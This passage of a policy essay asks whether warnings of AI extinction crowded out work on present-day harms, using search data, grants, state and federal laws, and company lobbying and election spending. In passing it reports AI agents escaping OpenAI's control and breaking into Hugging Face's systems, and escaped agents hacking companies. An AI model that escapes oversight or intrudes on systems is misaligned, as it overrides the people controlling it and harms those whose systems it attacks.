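| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to +0.39 | +0.5 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | +0.06 to +0.49 | +0.3 |
| Emily Bender | +0.4 | +0.20 to +0.59 | −0.1 |

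An effect of 0.3 is modest and would move a topic from the middle of its usual range to about the 62nd percentile. For ten of the 14 topics, the interval included zero. The two clear gains were for Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, while the two clear losses were for subjects rather than people or groups. The quarrel over extinction may have made some critics better known without helping their causes much, but four estimates are too few to be sure.

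The estimates also depend on the strong assumption that the causes missing from the data are independent of one another. This would be false if, for example, one busy week of technology news prompted searches about both extinction and copyright. Grunewald acknowledged that the model probably left out such causes.

The Twitter evidence is similarly ambiguous. Advocates for people harmed by AI today gained followers at least as fast during the extinction coverage as before it, and Bender, Arvind Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker each had a sudden jump in followers. But some of the new followers may have been interested in the debate about extinction rather than in present-day harms.

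Grunewald himself doubted the comparison with environmentalism. People sometimes point out that campaigners against overfishing don't call climate change a distraction. He thought such complaints were rare because few environmentalists care only about immediate local harms, and that those few do complain that climate change absorbs all the attention.

### Grants

The Ford Foundation's grants are the best evidence that funders had not lost interest in present-day harms. It gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, raising the yearly average from about $114,000 to $443,000. Its support for Timnit Gebru's organization, the Distributed AI Research Institute, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies said they would put more than $200 million into work on present-day harms,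 but they gave no timetable.

Foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so their staff may have largely decided on the August 2023 awards before the spring's warnings. Both recipients were among the best-known groups in the field, so their awards may not show how smaller groups fared, such as a legal aid office that helps people contest automated benefit decisions.

These grants can't show what funders did in 2026, when the heads of AI companies were talking about catastrophe. By then, some of the largest sums were political. The funds that favor AI safety spent well over $16 million to support Alex Bores in one House primary, more than ten times Ford's three-year grant to the Algorithmic Justice League. Bores also campaigned on job losses, so the spending was not solely about catastrophic risk. There is also no sign that the donors would otherwise have given the money to groups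 that fight biased software.

Grunewald came to think the question of distraction was unimportant, because people who agreed about the size of each risk would stop arguing about it. That conclusion seems hasty, because a committee chair who agreed with everyone else about the risks would still want to know whether a hearing on runaway agents would delay a bill on chatbots.

### What state committees and reporters wrote about

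Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, found that 31 American states had set up committees to study AI and advise lawmakers. They analyzed the reports that 18 of these committees had published between 2020 and 2025. They recorded every risk that a report mentioned, however briefly, and compared the results with a database of research literature on AI risks.

| Risk | State reports that mention it | Research literature that mentions it |
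|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 61% | 63% |
| Systems that work worse for some groups | 50% | 17% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 44% | 40% |
| Greater inequality and worse jobs | 44% | 41% |
| Environmental harm | 16% | 38% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 16% | 57% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human interests | 0% | 48% |

None of the reports discussed AI pursuing its own goals, the danger most moratorium campaigners emphasize. Most of the reports came out after the 2023 pause letter, so the letter's warnings did not dominate these committees' work. If anything, a state official who relied on the reports would have learned too little about catastrophic risks. However, the reports all predate the hacks of summer 2026, and committees writing now might choose different topics.

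The high figures for discrimination don't mean that the committees did much about it. Migineishvili and colleagues found that the reports discussed AI's benefits in far more depth than its risks. Present-day harms competed for space mainly with the promise of economic growth. Many recommendations were vague, such as a call to "enact legal protections against misuse of AI", or only proposed more study. Industry also supplied 19 of the 35 outside participants who informed New Jersey's committee, compared with 11 from universities and three from civic groups.

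News coverage up to 2024 was not mainly about extinction either. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, used an AI model to find and classify harms in articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They found 12,385 articles that described at least one harm. Among the American articles, 37 percent covered social, economic or environmental harms, 31 percent covered misuse, which includes scams, disinformation and cyberattacks, and 20 percent covered discrimination and toxic content. An article could count in more than one category.

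The category that includes rogue AI also appeared in 20 percent of American articles. It covers ordinary failures and unreliable products too, so the share about extinction must have been smaller, though the study doesn't report that share separately. Within this category, right-leaning outlets tended to write about the end of humanity, while left-leaning ones wrote more about chatbots with weak safeguards.

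Reporters wrote least about the risks of relying too much on AI or losing control of one's own decisions, which appeared in 9 percent of articles across the six countries. This category includes unhealthy attachment to chatbots, which became the most active subject of state AI lawmaking two years later. Light coverage did not stop legislators from acting, perhaps because a few lawsuits by bereaved parents had more influence than many ordinary news stories.

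The study could include only articles outside paywalls. It also combined nearly three years of coverage, so its figures can't show whether stories about discrimination became rarer when extinction was in the news. The figures end almost two years before Jacob Coxon resigned.

### What the states enacted

State legislatures have passed far more laws on present-day harms than on frontier models. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 144 AI-related laws enacted in 2025, up from 99 the year before, including 67 on deepfakes and two on the safety of frontier models. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) uses a different definition and counts 159 AI laws for 2025 and 109 for the first half of 2026. The table combines these accounts with later news, so it shows the general pattern better than exact trends.

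| Subject | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | 67 laws | More laws, in states led by either party |
| Companion chatbots | Laws in 2 states | 14 laws by July 1, then stricter ones in California and New York |
| Broad laws on discrimination by AI | None like Colorado's 2024 law; Texas banned intentional discrimination | Colorado cut back its 2024 law |
| Automated decisions in one field | At least 3 laws on health insurance reviews | At least 6 laws on health insurers; a California law on firing workers |
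| Frontier model safety | 2 laws | 1 law, in Illinois |
| Data centers | 37 laws | 28 laws by July 1 |

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes how Illinois joined California and New York in regulating frontier AI in 2026. Connecticut adopted one part of their approach, protecting whistleblowers at frontier companies. No other state seems to have adopted anything similar, even though frontier models had been central to the national debate for years.

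The number of laws is a poor measure of how much each one does. Deepfake laws are often short, and they mostly punish the person who makes or spreads an image. Only 28 of MultiState's 144 laws put specific duties on private companies that develop or use AI. A frontier law with reporting rules and fines may take a legislature more work than ten criminal provisions on deepfakes. Even so, a ratio of more than thirty deepfake laws to one frontier law is hard to reconcile with the claim that state lawmakers forgot about deepfakes.

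Discrimination is the present-day harm that lawmakers most plausibly neglected. None of the bills modeled on Colorado's broad 2024 law passed in 2025. Virginia's came closest, but the governor vetoed it, according to MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025). Texas banned the use of AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully, but its law does not treat unequal results alone as proof of intent. Colorado delayed its own law until June 2026, then scaled it back before it took effect. Brennen calls this a "near total collapse" of broad protection.

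Narrower laws partly fill the gap. California's No Robo Bosses Act bars employers from relying only on automated systems to discipline or fire workers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026, over the objections of the state's chamber of commerce, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026). Rejected applicants in Virginia still have only the older discrimination laws.

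### Growth in both subjects

Chatbot laws and frontier laws both increased between 2024 and 2026, but either could have increased more without the other. Copyright searches in Grunewald's data may be a similar case. They rose by 1.3 standard deviations after the spring of 2023, yet he estimated from his model that interest in existential risk was reducing them. Enthusiasm for ChatGPT could have raised the searches by more than the distraction, if there was one, lowered them.

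The same could be true of chatbot laws. Parents were suing companies and both parties wanted to protect children, so the number of laws was likely to rise whatever anyone wrote about extinction. Without discussion of frontier models, there might have been twenty laws by July instead of fourteen, or only ten if fear of powerful AI helped persuade legislators that they had to regulate the industry.

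Comparing states is more informative than comparing national totals. California and New York, the first states to pass frontier bills, also passed the first companion chatbot laws in the same year as those bills, and strengthened them in 2026. If frontier bills used up a legislature's capacity, these two states should have fallen behind on other AI harms. Migineishvili and colleagues cite research which found that states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws, which suggests that attention to AI can add to a state's capacity to deal with it.

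But California and New York have large legislatures that pass many technology laws each year, and states that already care about AI are the ones likely to set up committees. A small state with a session of a few weeks may have to choose between a frontier bill and bills on present-day harms. Finding out would require comparing similar small states with and without a serious frontier bill.

### Autumn 2026 in the states

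States acted on present-day harms in the autumn of 2026, when weeks of news coverage of extinction warnings should have made neglect most likely. Newsom signed several child safety bills on September 10, including one that requires independent audits of companion chatbots. In October, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a ban on a dozen kinds of "unsafe" chatbot behavior toward minors, such as claiming to have feelings or encouraging a child to keep secrets. The same month, eight states sued OpenAI for allegedly harming children and deceiving adults, according to Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*.

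This is good evidence that governors and attorneys general did not drop the subject, but weaker evidence about legislatures. California's legislature had finished for the year on August 31, before Coxon resigned and before Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, and most other states had finished by July. Newsom only had to sign bills that other people had spent months preparing. If the autumn's warnings crowded anything out of state legislatures, the effect will appear in the sessions that begin in January 2027.

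New York will also be a test of enforcement. In November its attorney general announced a legal unit for AI that will enforce both the state's frontier model law and its new chatbot law from January 1, 2027, according to Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). The unit will also handle intimate images shared without consent. Its lawyers could neglect chatbots whenever an AI agent escapes, but the state might never have hired a specialist team for chatbots alone.

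### Congress in 2026

Crowding out would be most likely in Congress, where all bills have to pass through the same two chambers. According to Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status*, the only AI measure the current Congress had enacted by the summer of 2026 was the Take It Down Act, which covers intimate images, including deepfakes. Congress had passed no law on catastrophic risk, so no such law had displaced the other bills on present-day harms.

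The children's bills had run into trouble before OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026. In December 2025 a House subcommittee advanced more than a dozen bills on online harms to children, some of them about chatbots. The narrower bills had support from both parties. The broader ones, including the Kids Online Safety Act, divided the parties over enforcement and over whether federal law should override state law, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The House Energy and Commerce Committee later passed children's safety bills, but they stalled in the Senate.

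The GUARD Act, which would keep AI companions away from minors, had passed the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously by the end of April, according to Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026). In August, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed the AI Fraud Accountability Act, which targets digital impersonation, as only introduced.

In one episode that summer, concern about a present-day harm appears to have crowded out work on catastrophic risk. On July 29, about a week after OpenAI disclosed the escape of its agents, Senator Ted Cruz postponed his committee's session on a package of AI bills because its members could not agree. He said the committee would turn to children's online safety in September instead. That subject was more familiar and less divisive, with support from both parties. The postponed package could have included a bill on catastrophic risk that Senators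 John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were preparing. Much of the children's legislation concerns social media, so the change was only partly a gain for children harmed by AI.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act, which might have had to go through as many as eight committees. They split it into 11 bills so that each committee could work on its own part. The House Science Committee passed the bills assigned to it in July, but by mid-September none of them had reached a vote of the full House, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Those bills were largely about research and training, and they stalled before a floor vote, just as the bills on harm did.

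The rules for frontier models went to the Energy and Commerce Committee as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The committee also writes consumer protection law and handles children's online safety, so the two subjects compete most directly for its staff and hearing days. Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November. That would leave one less day for chatbots, although the committee might otherwise have spent the day on an unrelated subject, such as telephone networks.

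By September, most of the pressure on lawmakers concerned powerful AI. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) listed bills to require shutdown controls, track AI agents and ban superintelligence. The House had one week left before its election recess.

Three frontier bills were on the table by early December, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in strictness:

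- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before they release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and let regulators limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of it would take effect only after 18 months.

The SAFE AI Act would also hold developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people. A company hacked by an escaped AI agent could benefit. The bills offer much less to a girl whose classmates made a fake nude image of her, or to a job applicant scored unfairly by hiring software.

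By the end of the year, lawmakers in Washington had clearly shifted their efforts toward frontier models. This supports the first premise of the distraction argument, that warnings raise attention to catastrophe, although a series of real hacks also contributed. The evidence that this shift displaced work on present-day harms is weaker. The GUARD Act had already cleared a committee in the spring, while the SAFE AI Act was still a draft in December. The staff who wrote the frontier bills might otherwise have spent those months on discrimination, but there is no sign in the earlier record that Congress was about to pass a law on it.

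### The FTC's investigation

In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had issued subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios later reported that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

Sarah Myers West had complained in 2023 that talk of long-term risks distracted from enforcing existing laws. The FTC's investigation used one of those laws during the year's most alarming months, and safeguards and privacy matter to users whether or not they expect a catastrophe. The investigation therefore does not clearly belong to either side.

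The FTC also enforces the Take It Down Act, however, and a lawyer who spends a day reading Anthropic's internal messages can't spend it pursuing a website that ignores requests to remove intimate images. If the agency brought in extra people, or moved them from cases unrelated to AI, victims of deepfakes lost nothing. The number of Take It Down cases before and after the summer would be much better evidence than the investigation's existence of whether this enforcement suffered.

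### Preemption and lobbying

Federal pressure on the states explains some of the stalled protections better than talk of extinction does. In December 2025 President Trump ordered officials to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and to consider withholding broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. The order said the federal government should not preempt state laws on certain subjects, including child safety and data centers. By July 1, 2026, 29 states had passed AI laws, down from 39 at the same point in 2025. The new laws focused more on children, data centers and consumer protection, and Brennen thinks federal pressure helped cause the shift.

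Fear of extinction would not obviously produce that pattern, since it gives legislators no reason to regulate chatbots for children and leave discrimination alone. Supporters of the distraction argument could reply that their account of attention explains both results, because a child's suicide is shocking while people are used to biased scoring. If so, one present-day harm has crowded out another, and ending the moratorium campaigns would not help.

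The evidence for preemption also has gaps. States that had not passed AI laws by July stood to receive more broadband money on average ($921 million against $742 million), which fits the idea that the threat worked. But Brennen calculated that the averages would reverse once California passed a law, so the result depends on one state. The discrimination bills also began failing before Trump's order. Republicans in Congress had proposed a ban on state AI laws earlier in 2025, which may have discouraged some states, but Virginia's governor vetoed his state's bill that year though no federal law required him to.

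Business lobbying is another plausible cause. Discrimination rules apply to every bank, employer and insurer that uses scoring software, so they have many potential opponents, whereas few companies want to defend sexual deepfakes. This would help explain why states passed 67 deepfake laws in a year when every discrimination bill like Colorado's failed. It doesn't explain everything, because California's employers fought the No Robo Bosses Act and lost.

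Federal preemption has threatened state laws on present-day harms and on frontier models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the federal government has also opposed state rules for frontier models. The people resisting new laws in Washington were not preoccupied with catastrophe. Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", and House speaker Mike Johnson said AI legislation could not be rushed.

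A law on catastrophic risk could still hurt people harmed by AI today if Congress offered the industry preemption of state laws in exchange. The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have put a three-year block on state laws about how companies build models, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them. Trahan's office said the draft would override a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarks. Artists use those summaries to learn whether a company has trained on their work. The draft also included a provision for workers that would have required companies to disclose mass layoffs related to AI, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

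Several people who worry about AI catastrophe objected to the draft's preemption of state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal plan yet for frontier safety but judged that its preemption would make it do more harm than good. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised its attention to loss of control but also opposed the preemption. ArcaMax quoted him as saying that state laws on child safety and consumer protection did far more for Americans. None of the three frontier bills in December would override stronger state laws. Only one had a Republican backer, though, and preemption is an obvious concession to offer in return for more Republican support.

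## Whether companies use talk of catastrophe to avoid accountability

Business lobbying seems to have stalled more protections against AI discrimination than warnings of extinction have. Some critics think the two are connected, because many of the warnings now come from companies that also lobby.

### The charge

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of the leading AI companies announced a voluntary safety accord at the White House that had no legal force and relied on the companies to police themselves. Two days later Timnit Gebru, who had just won a Right Livelihood Award for her work on AI's harms, told Democracy Now! that claims of existential risk were overblown and that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture". Regulatory capture means that an industry has gained control of the rules meant to restrain it.

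Critics accuse AI companies of endorsing fears of catastrophe, and calls to slow down, because they profit from doing so. In their view, the fears help sell the companies' products by making them seem powerful. They also turn lawmakers toward rules for future systems, which the companies can help write because they know those systems best. While everyone waits for those rules, the companies put off paying for the harm their products do now.

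Avoiding accountability could be worth a lot of money to AI companies. In November 2025 alone, victims and their families brought seven product liability suits against OpenAI over psychological harm they blamed on ChatGPT. Batt and Dinçer (2025) thought the suits might grow into a mass action (*November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup*).

Lina Khan, the former FTC chair, sees a precedent in Meta, which began setting up bodies to oversee itself around 2018. She thinks it did so mainly to keep the government away. Almost a decade later, jury trials revealed that Meta had concealed evidence of serious harm to children and teenagers. Gabriela Ramos welcomed a slowdown in AI, but wrote in The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* that Amodei's first plan for pacing could be an effort to get ahead of government regulation just as pressure to regulate was building.

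### The same accusation from the other side

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, also called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), he argued that audits and risk assessments are fixed costs that a giant company with one family of models can absorb, but that they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

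Sacks and Gebru make nearly opposite complaints. Gebru fears that the companies will escape the law by regulating themselves, while Sacks fears a law so demanding that only the largest companies could obey it. He prefers to leave safety to the developers, and in September he told CBS News that worry about AI "is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Both could be right about a rule that cost Anthropic very little and a start-up a great deal. But evidence that a rule is strict supports Sacks's complaint and weakens Gebru's.

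Neither version fits the November plan very well. Gebru spoke two months before Amodei published the plan, which would let the authorities block a company's training runs. That power is hard to describe as self-policing. As for Sacks's objection, the plan applies to companies at or near the frontier, so most businesses that adapt small models would not have to follow it. However, Congress could set the threshold too low or fail to raise it as computing gets cheaper.

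Gebru's description better fits a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In the summer of 2026, he suggested a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organization that oversees American stockbrokers. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) report that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the idea. Ramzanali and Lenhart would prefer a new public agency that also protected people's data and promoted competition. They think rules for a few frontier companies may be necessary but would not address most of the problems those companies cause.

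### The subscribers' lawsuit

Companies could also profit from a slowdown without any new rules. If rivals agree to release better models less often, each can spend less on training and charge its subscribers the same price.

On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this makes subscriptions less valuable. They say the agreement was made mostly on September 12, when the other companies' leaders endorsed Amodei's essay within hours (CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). They trace the coordination back to July, when employees of several laboratories signed the letter on pacing. They object only to companies agreeing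 to slow down together, not to a company doing so by itself for safety (Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*).

Amodei had asked in the essay for a narrow government waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Cartels don't usually ask for permission in public, though a public agreement can still break antitrust law. The subscribers' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, evidently takes the warnings seriously. He said that AI "could kill us all" if profit-seeking companies decided by private agreement how safe it had to be.

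The case had made little progress by early December. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other companies and invoked arbitration, in which a private arbitrator settles a dispute instead of a court. The subscribers opposed both moves on October 27 (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By November 16 the judge had refused to let SpaceXAI separate from the other companies (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling was procedural, so it is not evidence that the companies made an illegal agreement.

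### Replies to the charge

Companies rarely promote a product by warning that it might kill its users. In answering the distraction argument, Swoboda and colleagues pointed out that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. A critic can reply that those dangers were already hurting people who could sue, while a predicted extinction gives no one grounds to sue. But warnings can create legal trouble too. Negligence depends partly on what a company could have foreseen, and a company that has spent years warning of rogue agents will struggle to argue in court that it couldn't have foreseen one.

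If companies' warnings of catastrophe are advertising, they have worked much better on investors than on voters or officials. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on November 19, the largest stock market debut in history, two months after its chief executive warned that AI agents might take over the internet. In an NBC exit poll that month, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that by late October AI's leaders were becoming a "monumental political liability" in Washington.

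Many people who warn of catastrophe have no stake in an AI company. In November, four nonprofits asked a California court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or releasing new models. They cited past cyberattacks and the danger that AI might escape human control, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. The four include Public Citizen, a consumer group that has fought corporations for decades, and Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online. A court order against building new models would probably not serve the companies.

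Some employees have risked their own money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep the shares, but he didn't know it would when he refused. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic two months before its listing, although leaving a job is weaker evidence of sincerity than giving up shares one already has.

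Researchers can sincerely fear a catastrophe while their company's lobbyists use that fear to the company's advantage. So the company's sacrifices are better evidence of its motives, and Anthropic has made at least one. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), it delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and compliance, and is moving more than 100 other employees as well. Smaller research runs continued, which will make up for some of the delay. A company that has just raised $81.3 billion can absorb a six-week delay, so the sacrifice is real but fairly small.

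### What four companies did about AI bills

Companies' lobbying is a better test than their speeches of whether they use talk of catastrophe to avoid accountability. If they do, we would expect them to support rules on frontier safety and resist rules on present-day harms. If they don't, we would expect their positions to depend on how much each rule would cost them, whichever harm it addresses.

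The table shows what four companies did, based on their letters, public statements and press reports of their lobbying. SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act are about catastrophic risks from frontier models. AB 1064 would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging suicide.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
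| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | Asked for weaker enforcement, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed |
| SB 53, California (law, 2025) | Endorsed | Asked the governor to accept federal or European commitments instead | No prominent public position | Lobbied against it, then called it a positive step |
| RAISE Act, New York (law, 2025) | Criticized an early version, welcomed the law | Welcomed the law | No prominent public position | Opposed through a trade group |
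| AB 1064, California (vetoed 2025) | No prominent public position | Opposed through a trade group | Opposed through trade groups | Opposed through trade groups |
| Liability | Opposed an Illinois bill to limit it (2026) | Supported the Illinois bill | Asked the White House to limit developers' responsibility for misuse by others (2025) | Objected to liability for what others do with its open models (2024) |
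| Federal preemption of state laws | Opposed a ten-year ban on state AI rules (2025) | Asked for preemption (2025) | Asked for preemption (2025) | Reportedly lobbied for the ten-year ban (2025) |

SB 1047 was the strictest of the frontier bills, and three of the four companies fought it. It would have required safety plans for the largest models and let the state's attorney general sue if a developer's failures led to a disaster. OpenAI's opposition is the most striking because Sam Altman had told the Senate in 2023 that a new agency should license the most powerful models. In a letter to the bill's author the next year, the company argued that such rules belonged in federal law. This opposition counts against the idea that companies warn of catastrophe to get frontier rules. It fits a more cynical version of the charge, that they do so to look responsible and then oppose any binding rule.

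The companies grew more supportive of regulation as the proposed rules became milder. California's SB 53 mainly requires frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it pointed out that it and other leading developers already followed similar practices. The law would therefore cost it little and would stop rivals from saving money by doing less. New York's governor negotiated the RAISE Act down to something close to SB 53 before signing it, and OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the result.

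Anthropic comes closest to the pattern the charge predicts, because it supported frontier rules more often than the other companies did. But it also opposed the ten-year ban on state AI laws, which would have blocked state rules on deepfakes, chatbots and biased hiring software as well as on frontier AI. A company that wanted to escape responsibility for present-day harms would have welcomed that ban.

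The companies' positions on children's safety reflect their products. Anthropic requires users of its chatbot to be adults, so a ban on companion chatbots for children would hardly affect it. Meta, which has many young users, has campaigned for laws that make app stores check ages. Google, which runs an app store, complained that Meta was trying to shift its own responsibility onto others. They disagreed because each wanted the other to bear the burden of addressing the same harm. OpenAI took a middle course in January 2026, when it joined Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, in backing a ballot measure on chatbot safety.

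The Illinois bill is the best evidence that companies use talk of catastrophe to avoid liability, though it only partly supports that claim. WIRED reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported the bill and then that Anthropic opposed it. The bill would have protected frontier developers from liability for disasters, such as the deaths of 100 or more people, if they had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI was plainly trying to limit what it might have to pay. But the bill covered catastrophes, so it would have done little to protect a company from a lawsuit over one teenager's suicide. OpenAI would also have had less reason to want this protection if it saw catastrophe as just a marketing story.

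Overall, cost explains the companies' positions in the table better than the theory that they use talk of catastrophe to avoid accountability. But the two explanations are hard to separate, because avoiding accountability is one way of avoiding costs. A company that welcomed cheap rules on catastrophe and fought expensive ones on present-day harms would fit both explanations, and OpenAI has come fairly close to this since 2025. The record is also incomplete. California's lobbying disclosures list the bills a company lobbied on but not which side it took, and companies often leave opposition to trade groups. Google's silence on SB 53 and the RAISE Act could mean indifference or quiet opposition.

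The industry can also avoid liability without talking about catastrophe. In March 2026 the White House urged Congress to override state AI laws, create no new regulator and shield developers from liability. On child safety, it favored parental controls and warned against "open-ended liability", according to *America’s AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis* (MacCleery, 2026). President Trump dismisses warnings of catastrophe, so companies did not need such warnings to win his administration's support for protection from lawsuits.

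### Money in the midterms

The industry's political spending in 2026 is harder to reconcile with the claim that companies use talk of catastrophe to avoid accountability. Two rival networks of super PACs, which may spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not give money to candidates, led the spending on AI. Leading the Future got much of its money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. Anthropic and Amodei helped fund the other network, Public First.

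Stan (2026) wrote in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that the industry's funds aimed to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who pushed them. According to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, the two sides disagreed mainly over whether a single federal system should override state laws.

The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, according to an analysis of campaign records by The Intercept, summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). They spent $21.3 million of it on the New York primary of Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a frontier safety law. Leading the Future, which OpenAI's president was funding, helped to defeat Bores, even though OpenAI had welcomed the law. If the company's leaders had wanted frontier rules to shield them from other laws, Bores would have been an ally.

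Brockman's donations were personal, and he may not have chosen the network's targets. He also changed course somewhat. In September he backed out of giving the network another $25 million, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, which cited the New York Times. That month Altman endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown, and on November 30 he and Brockman jointly proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence.

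Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates for Congress won. Forty-one of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, but many of them held safe seats. The group's largest general election expense was more than $4.1 million to support a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost.

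The winning candidates Public First supported included Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, whom NDTV Profit credits as an architect of Colorado's AI discrimination law. Money from people worried about catastrophe therefore helped elect someone known for regulating a present-day harm, which is the opposite of what one would expect if talk of catastrophe were a way for companies to avoid accountability. Public First may still have backed Rutinel because he was likely to win and generally favored regulation.

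Meta ran its own political operation and put tens of millions of dollars into funds for state elections. State legislators were writing most of the laws on chatbots and deepfakes, so the spending is consistent with resistance to rules on present-day harms. But Meta's leaders have talked much less about catastrophe than Anthropic's or OpenAI's, which makes the spending poor evidence that companies use such talk to avoid accountability.

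Some of the money is hard to trace. The Intercept reported that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that the side that wants stricter regulation also has a transparency problem. Both AI networks spent far less than Elon Musk, who put more than $445 million into the elections. Musk runs an AI company and backed the September slowdown, but he had many other reasons to support Republicans.

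### What a selfish motive would prove

Even if a leaked memo showed that Anthropic's executives had written every one of their warnings to raise the share price, the warnings could still be correct. A company that sells smoke alarms benefits when people are afraid of fire, but fire is still a real danger. Similarly, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, regardless of what OpenAI hoped to gain by talking about it.

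A company's motive matters when its word is the only evidence. If a company announces that an unreleased model is too dangerous to sell, outsiders can't easily tell whether the claim is a discovery or an advertisement, so they have reason to discount it. They have less reason once someone independent can check it. On November 30 Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers were alarmed enough to form an emergency review group, VandeHei and Allen reported. Anthropic's motive for the disclosure hardly matters to them, because they can study the mathematics themselves. Amodei proposes placing independent evaluators inside the companies, which would make it possible to check more claims of this kind.

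The memo would also not show that lawmakers had been drawn away from present-day harms. Executives can try to distract lawmakers and fail, as the year's new chatbot laws suggest, and a sincere warning can distract them unintentionally.

Miranda Bogen, who directs an AI governance laboratory at the Center for Democracy and Technology, works on the harms people already experience and has not focused on self-improving AI. But she told Between The Lines, in *AI Potential Danger Provokes Calls for Development Slow Down, Regulation*, that the two concerns share a cause, because companies under pressure make decisions too quickly to consider the risks. If she is right, a slowdown that executives want for selfish reasons might still help the people her organization worries about.

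The companies' warnings do not appear to be why Colorado legislators cut back the state's discrimination law. The legislators did so in the same year that AI executives called for a slowdown, but months before Amodei's first essay. MacCleery attributes the cutback to pressure from more than 150 industry lobbyists, and her explanation does not involve warnings of extinction.
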